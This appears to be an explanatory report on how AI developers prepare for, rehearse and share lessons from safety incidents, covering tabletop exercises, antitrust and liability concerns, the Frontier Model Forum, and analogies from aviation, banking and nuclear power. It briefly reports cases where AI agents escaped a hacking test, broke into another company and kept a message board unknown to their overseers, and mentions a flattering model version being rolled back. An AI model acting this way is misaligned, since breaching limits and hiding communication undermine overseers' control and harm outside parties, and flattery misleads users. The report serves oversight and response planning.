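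Anthropic also reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, with strict criteria to meet before each team could return to its usual job. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents this as part of the response, but Anthropic's post dates it to the spring. The earlier date makes the reassignment less reassuring, because it means a large, well-organised effort had already taken place and, by Anthropic's account, had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outsiders.

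The long pauses also make the June decision look worse, because a company that could stop training for two weeks could have stopped one test for an afternoon.

### Was there a plan?

OpenAI had a response plan before July, which its report calls the "existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan". The company is now adding a procedure for misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The procedure will set triggers by severity, specify which teams must take part, and clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The old plan was probably vague on these points for this kind of incident, since OpenAI is adding them now. The company also admits that agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, so asking staff to choose a category first can cause problems.

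There is no public evidence, including in the companies' statements about exercises, that either had rehearsed an incident like these. Anthropic's August post describes many technical corrections but no response plan or exercise.

A tabletop exercise would not have prevented all of this, because no discussion would have revealed an unknown flaw in the package store or a forgotten version of a model. If OpenAI had rehearsed the June alarm, the players might well have left the test running too, because they would have trusted the same sealed environment. An exercise would have been more likely to expose the problem with the Medicare notification. If a facilitator had asked whom the company would call in Canberra, somebody would have noticed that its contact there was a public inbox.

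Other developers can use the June alarm as an inject, giving their on-call engineers the facts OpenAI's responders had on 27 June, with the names changed. Engineers who have read about the Hugging Face incident will probably guess the right answer, so planners should mix in a few harmless alarms.

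## How do secrecy and competition limit exercises and shared lessons?

Other developers can rehearse OpenAI's June alarm, but OpenAI published it only after its agents had broken into another company. Companies usually keep the results of their exercises private, as well as near misses that harm nobody.

### Six reasons for keeping quiet

| Reason | What it mostly blocks | What a company could share anyway |
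|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Outside players and observers | Who made each decision and how long it took |
| Security of weights and monitoring | Realistic scenarios that outsiders can read | Whether a control worked, without how it works |
| Hazardous technical detail | Realistic scenarios about misuse | The same scenario without the dangerous text |
| Legal liability | Written after-action reports | A list of completed corrections |
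| Antitrust law | Joint exercises with rivals | Threats, faults and fixes, but not release dates |
| Reputation | Published after-action reports | The date of the last exercise and the number of serious faults still open |

Trade secrets are a fairly weak reason not to share lessons from exercises. A scenario about a training run may reveal how a company trains its models, but the faults that exercises reveal rarely depend on those details. The fictional company could tell its rivals: "Only one person could stop a training run, and he was on a plane. We took 38 minutes to decide. Our on-call engineer can now stop a run without asking." A competitor would learn nothing about the model from this. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that safety research is largely separate from performance research, so companies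 can share their safety work without revealing the rest. The main exception is an incident with an unreleased model, because describing the incident would reveal the model's capabilities to rivals.

Security is the best of the six reasons. A thief who reads a company's after-action report learns which alarms don't work, and a future model might learn this too if the report ends up in its training data. But much of this danger goes away once staff fix the alarms. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and an AI developer could share its findings on a similar schedule.

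The danger of spreading hazardous detail is real but limited, because players rehearsing a pathogen incident don't need the actual design. The facilitator can give the biologist a card that reads "this would probably work", and a small cleared group can separately test whether she would have recognised that herself.

#### Lawyers and after-action reports

An after-action report is a dated list of faults the company knew about. If one of those faults later hurts somebody, the victim's lawyer will ask for the report. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but that rule doesn't protect a report the company wrote before the accident. This is a reasonable worry, since California is already suing OpenAI.

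Having lawyers direct an investigation doesn't always keep the findings out of court. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on its data breach, partly because the bank would have wanted a similar report anyway. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on breaches. They found that lawyers trying to preserve legal privilege often tell investigators to leave out recommendations or to write no report at all, so the staff who need to fix the problem may never read what caused it.

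The most damaging document in court is probably an exercise report listing serious problems that the company still hasn't fixed a year later. Fixing them quickly can reduce that risk and is also the purpose of the exercise.

#### Antitrust

American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree on things like prices or output. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, AI safety work resembles such sharing when it concerns model vulnerabilities, incident reports or defensive techniques.

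Officials seem to agree that companies can do joint safety work without an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet with any leading developer that has a concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is more suspicious, and said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect large companies from smaller competitors. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the calls for an exemption suggest.

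The antitrust risk is greater when rivals discuss slowing down together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, and Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit that accuses leading developers of such an agreement. Guidance from officials wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether companies need special protection to coordinate a slower rollout.

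A joint tabletop exercise could raise antitrust concerns if the facilitator asked three rivals whether they should all pause training. It would be safer for each company to write down its own decision and show it only to the facilitator. With that precaution, antitrust law is a poor reason to avoid joint exercises.

#### Reputation

Embarrassment may well be the strongest reason companies stay silent, though none of them gives it as a reason. A headline about a developer failing its own safety exercise would be unpleasant, even if the exercise was meant to find faults.

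Some developers do share facts that carry little risk of embarrassment, though. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese developer Z.ai reported that it had held at least one live emergency drill in the past 12 months and had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. OpenAI described on-call rotations and a real case in which it rolled back an overly flattering version of its model GPT-4o. Both answers are self-reported, and neither describes a fault found through an exercise.

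### Who pays for preparation?

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers spend too little on preparing for failures because each one bears the cost while others share the benefit. A company that prepares well has to pay for staff time and standby capacity, and sometimes slow its own work. If it then contains an incident early, it also protects hospitals, power companies and rival developers that paid nothing toward the preparation.

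In an example with invented numbers, companies A and B each decide whether to prepare thoroughly, which includes sharing what they learn. Preparing costs a company $10 million a year and saves it $6 million in expected losses. It also saves the other company $6 million, because that company can copy the corrections and faces fewer attacks that began at the first company.

| | B prepares | B doesn't prepare |
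|---|---|---|
| **A prepares** | A gains $2 million, B gains $2 million | A loses $4 million, B gains $6 million |
| **A doesn't prepare** | A gains $6 million, B loses $4 million | Neither gains or loses |

If B prepares, A gains $2 million by preparing and $6 million by not preparing. If B doesn't prepare, A loses $4 million by preparing and nothing by not preparing. So whatever B does, A does better by not preparing. The same is true for B, so neither prepares and both gain nothing, although each would have gained $2 million if both had prepared.

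Companies do some preparation because some of it pays for itself. A $3 million programme that saved its owner $6 million would be worthwhile whatever the rival did. The argument therefore implies that companies will prepare too little, rather than not at all.

Disclosing response plans also has disadvantages that aren't financial. Mengesha points out that ambiguity preserves a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors and lets its managers decide case by case. Once the fictional company has told outsiders that an engineer will stop any run whose agents contact an unapproved system, its chief operating officer can't quietly waive the rule because a partner wants the model by Monday.

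#### If one company's incident hurts them all

Nuclear operators accepted confidential peer review because they feared that an accident at one company could ruin the others. If AI developers face the same risk, they should want to share lessons.

Suppose that in this example, an incident at A also costs B money through lost public trust or new restrictions. A's preparation is then worth more to B, say $9 million a year instead of $6 million, and B's preparation is worth $9 million to A. If both prepare, each gains $5 million. But a company gains $9 million if only its rival prepares and still loses $4 million if it prepares alone, so each remains tempted to leave the work to the other.

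Shared danger makes A care more about B's preparation. This gives A a good reason to share its lessons, press for common standards and let B inspect it in return for inspecting B. It can explain why rivals set up a group that checks its members, but it doesn't give a company much reason to prepare thoroughly without one.

AI developers may also share less of an interest in preventing each other's accidents than nuclear operators did. In 1979, most American nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so an accident at one brought no customers to the others. Many businesses, however, can switch AI models within days. Suppose developer A finds a fault that developer B probably has too, and a warning would cut the chance of a serious incident at B from 5% to 4%. If the incident would lead to new restrictions that cost A $300 million, the warning is worth $3 million to A. If it would lead to no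 restrictions and bring A $100 million worth of B's customers, the warning costs A $1 million.

The main effect of a small failure is probably to move customers from one AI developer to another, while a catastrophe could bring restrictions on all of them. The attack on Hugging Face had some of this wider effect, since Holland & Knight reports that Anthropic's chief executive cited it as evidence that the whole industry's safeguards were insufficient. Companies therefore have more reason to share lessons about rare catastrophes than about small failures, even though small failures happen often enough to learn from.

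### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information, and only members take part. The agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

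These categories seem to leave out most of what goes into an after-action report. The agreement covers new jailbreaks and a model's ability to break into computers. A finding such as "Our on-call staff had no rule for incomplete evidence" doesn't obviously fit, because it describes a fault in the company, not the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, lists nine permitted uses for shared information, including strengthening response plans. A member can therefore use news of a threat to improve its own plan, but has no clear way to learn where another member's plan failed.

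It is hard to tell how well the agreement works. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, but it gave no figures and described no incident that the sharing had prevented. The Forum plans to try the arrangement with non-member companies, starting with other leading developers. That would help, because the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, which isn't a member, systematically shares information about incidents with other companies.

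The agreement doesn't seem to have worked in the harder case of the 2026 incidents. According to a congressman, Anthropic began searching its old tests only after OpenAI had gone public in July, so it apparently got no useful warning through the Forum. But early that month, OpenAI's own incident leaders didn't know about the agents' message board, so they couldn't have told other companies about it then.

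#### Sharing and reporting

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing between companies from mandatory reports to governments. It warns that companies will limit what they say in a sharing group if taking part can trigger a duty to report. It therefore prefers voluntary channels for near misses.

This is a realistic account of how companies behave. But the Forum's members would themselves have to report, so they benefit from narrow rules. If near misses go only to a private group, everyone outside it has to find the same faults on their own.

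The Forum also wants reporting deadlines that allow time for thorough analysis. OpenAI's late warning to Services Australia shows how serious a problem delay can be when the affected organisation needs to act. A short early notice followed by updates, as in the EU's Code of Practice, allows time for analysis without delaying the warning. The Forum is right, however, that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the ability to respond.

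On 14 May, two days after publishing the brief, the Frontier Model Forum presented the same ideas at a NIST workshop. Its slides recommend building response procedures "carefully" and using what companies already have for other kinds of incident, but they don't mention exercises. The brief calls tested escalation procedures an advantage but doesn't propose that members test theirs together.

### How other industries share

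#### Pilots

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

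The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has therefore received the reports, removed the names and published the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports. They can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because people choose what to report.

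AI developers could copy the neutral recipient and the limited protection for near misses. Anonymity would be harder. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are so few leading AI developers that a description such as "a large developer's agents escaped from a hacking test in July" would identify the company immediately. The recipient could publish lessons once a year, without dates or descriptions of the model. Annual publication would be too slow for an urgent flaw, so other developers would need a separate confidential alert.

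#### Banks and electricity companies

Since the late 1990s, American banks, electricity companies and companies in other industries have set up information-sharing and analysis centres. A member sends in details of an attack, and the centre can remove the member's name before alerting the other members. Many centres use colour labels to show how widely recipients may share the information. For example, a red label restricts it to the individuals who received it, while a green label allows them to share it across their industry.

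These industries also hold exercises together and publish some of the results. In 2013, more than 500 people from about 50 organisations took part in Quantum Dawn 2, a simulated cyberattack on American stock markets. A trade association organised the exercise, and the accounting firm Deloitte observed it and published an after-action report. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation has run a similar exercise, GridEx, every two years since 2011 and publishes the main lessons. The corporation also enforces reliability rules, so it keeps the information-sharing centre that runs GridEx apart from its enforcement staff.

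The public reports are fairly general and don't identify which banks or utilities did badly, which makes them less useful to an engineer looking for a specific fix. But banks compete fiercely and have still managed to rehearse together, publish a report and stay within antitrust law, so AI developers would struggle to explain why they can't do the same.

### An exercise that rivals could share

Shoker and colleagues listed tabletop exercises among their proposals in 2023. They also noted that other industries protect shared incident data with anonymisation, trusted third parties and confidentiality agreements. The JCDC exercises put a few rivals in one room, but mainly to practise sharing information with the government. A neutral host could use the same protections to test each company's own plan:

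1. Each company privately gives the host one fault from a past exercise or near miss.
2. The host invents a developer and a model, and writes a scenario that includes several of these faults.
3. Each company plays in its own room, with its own response plan, which it shows to nobody else.
4. The host returns each company's times and decisions alongside the range for the whole group.
5. The host publishes the pooled results and the lessons that came up more than once.

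Suppose four companies take 6, 9, 31 and 44 minutes to decide whether to stop a run. The slowest would learn that its delay isn't normal, which it couldn't discover by exercising alone, and it could ask the host what rule the fastest company uses. The companies could make this comparison without seeing each other's monitoring systems.

Companies would still need private exercises on their own systems, which the shared one can't replace.

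The host of a joint exercise shouldn't be able to punish the participants. Pilots send safety reports to NASA rather than the FAA for the same reason, since the FAA can penalize them. The Frontier Model Forum already has confidentiality arrangements, but it depends on its members. NIST is a better candidate for host because it writes standards and can't fine anyone.

### Legal protection in the United States

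The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. It would probably cover details of how a thief reached a model's weights, but not a customer's attempt to design a pathogen or a finding that a response plan named no deputy. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes a new antitrust exemption for AI safety, modeled on the one in the act.

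The act may not last. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and it has since lapsed twice, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, but the Senate failed in July to open debate on its own version. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

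A lawyer can't easily approve a permanent sharing arrangement under a law that Congress renews for a few months at a time. Industry groups make the same complaint about Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse where companies and agencies work together to find and patch vulnerabilities, because they say it depends on the law's protections.

Reporting duties are also growing. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, a federal rule expected to take effect in early 2027 will require most larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. Notes from an information-sharing meeting could show when a company first believed an incident had occurred, which gives its lawyers another reason to keep people from attending.

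### A registry of response plans

Mengesha proposes that organisations share their intentions before an incident as well as lessons after one. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan for the scenarios that concern them, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would date the plans, compare them and point out gaps. The scenarios could be widely available, but access to the plans would be restricted.

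Comparing the plans is the most useful part, because plans that look sensible alone can conflict in ways that appear only when someone reads them together. Suppose that under a developer's plan for stolen weights, its cloud provider will cut off any server running the copy within 15 minutes. Under the provider's plan, it acts only on a written request from the customer's legal department, which is closed at weekends. A second developer might plan to send its hospital customers to a rival's model during an outage, while the rival plans to stop accepting new customers in that situation.

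Mengesha thinks a minimal version needs only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, regular tabletop exercises and a body to review the plans. One developer, one cloud provider and one agency could start with three scenarios. Not every company or country would have to join. He argues that even partial participation helps because participants know more about what the others will do.

He concedes that the registry could fail in several ways:

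- The library might be too narrow to include the incident that happens, or too broad for anyone to prepare properly.
- Organisations might treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation.
- They might file impressive plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out.
- Companies might influence the choice of scenarios to avoid awkward ones, or officials might use it to expand their own powers.

Regular exercises partly address the false confidence and the empty promises, provided the organisations use their filed plans in them. The reviewing body could also reject any plan that doesn't name a role, an action and a time limit.

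His proposed incentives may cause new problems. They include easier access to government contracts for companies with good plans, and bonds that a company forfeits if it doesn't act when its own trigger is met. A company with a bond at stake has a reason to file a trigger that will almost never be met. It would be better to start without penalties and have the reviewers compare triggers across companies, since one that is much harder to meet than the others will stand out.

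A central collection of response plans would also attract thieves. Companies should leave out code words, phone numbers and monitoring details, because the authority doesn't need them to find a conflict between two plans.

### When responders aren't cleared

Secrecy can also keep information from a company's own responders. During the Second World War, most workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know what they were making. In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how a visiting colleague found them handling large tanks of uranium solution. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but nobody had told them that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction when mixed with water, so the plant could have had a fatal accident. Feynman was sent to explain the physics and to say that Los Alamos couldn't accept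 responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff were fully informed.

AI developers also limit who knows about their most valuable projects. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that during the development of OpenAI's o1 model, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. This protects against theft, but the secret projects often involve the newest models, which responders understand least.

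Secrecy can weaken an exercise in ways that are easy to miss. Planners who aren't cleared for a project can't write a scenario about it, so they write one about a product everyone knows. The exercise goes well, and the company concludes that its plan works, though it hasn't tested the plan on the secret project. If the planners are cleared but some players aren't, the facilitator has to give those players a vaguer version of the facts or exclude them from the exercise. The people who have to fix the problems it reveals may not be cleared to read the after-action report.

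A company can use its duty roster to estimate how often an alarm would reach someone who isn't allowed to know what the affected system is. If eight engineers take turns on call, one per night, and three of them are cleared for a particular project, the engineer on call is uncleared on five nights out of eight.

The best way to test whether a company's clearance rules would delay its incident response is to apply them during a tabletop. The facilitator puts the key log in an envelope that only cleared staff may open, and an evaluator times how long it takes to reach someone who can both read the log and make a decision. If that takes an hour, the company can clear more of its on-call staff, or give them emergency access that works immediately and records who used it.

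Responders don't need clearance for the first steps of a symptom-based playbook, so the stop command should work on secret projects too. The decision to restart can wait until someone with clearance is available.
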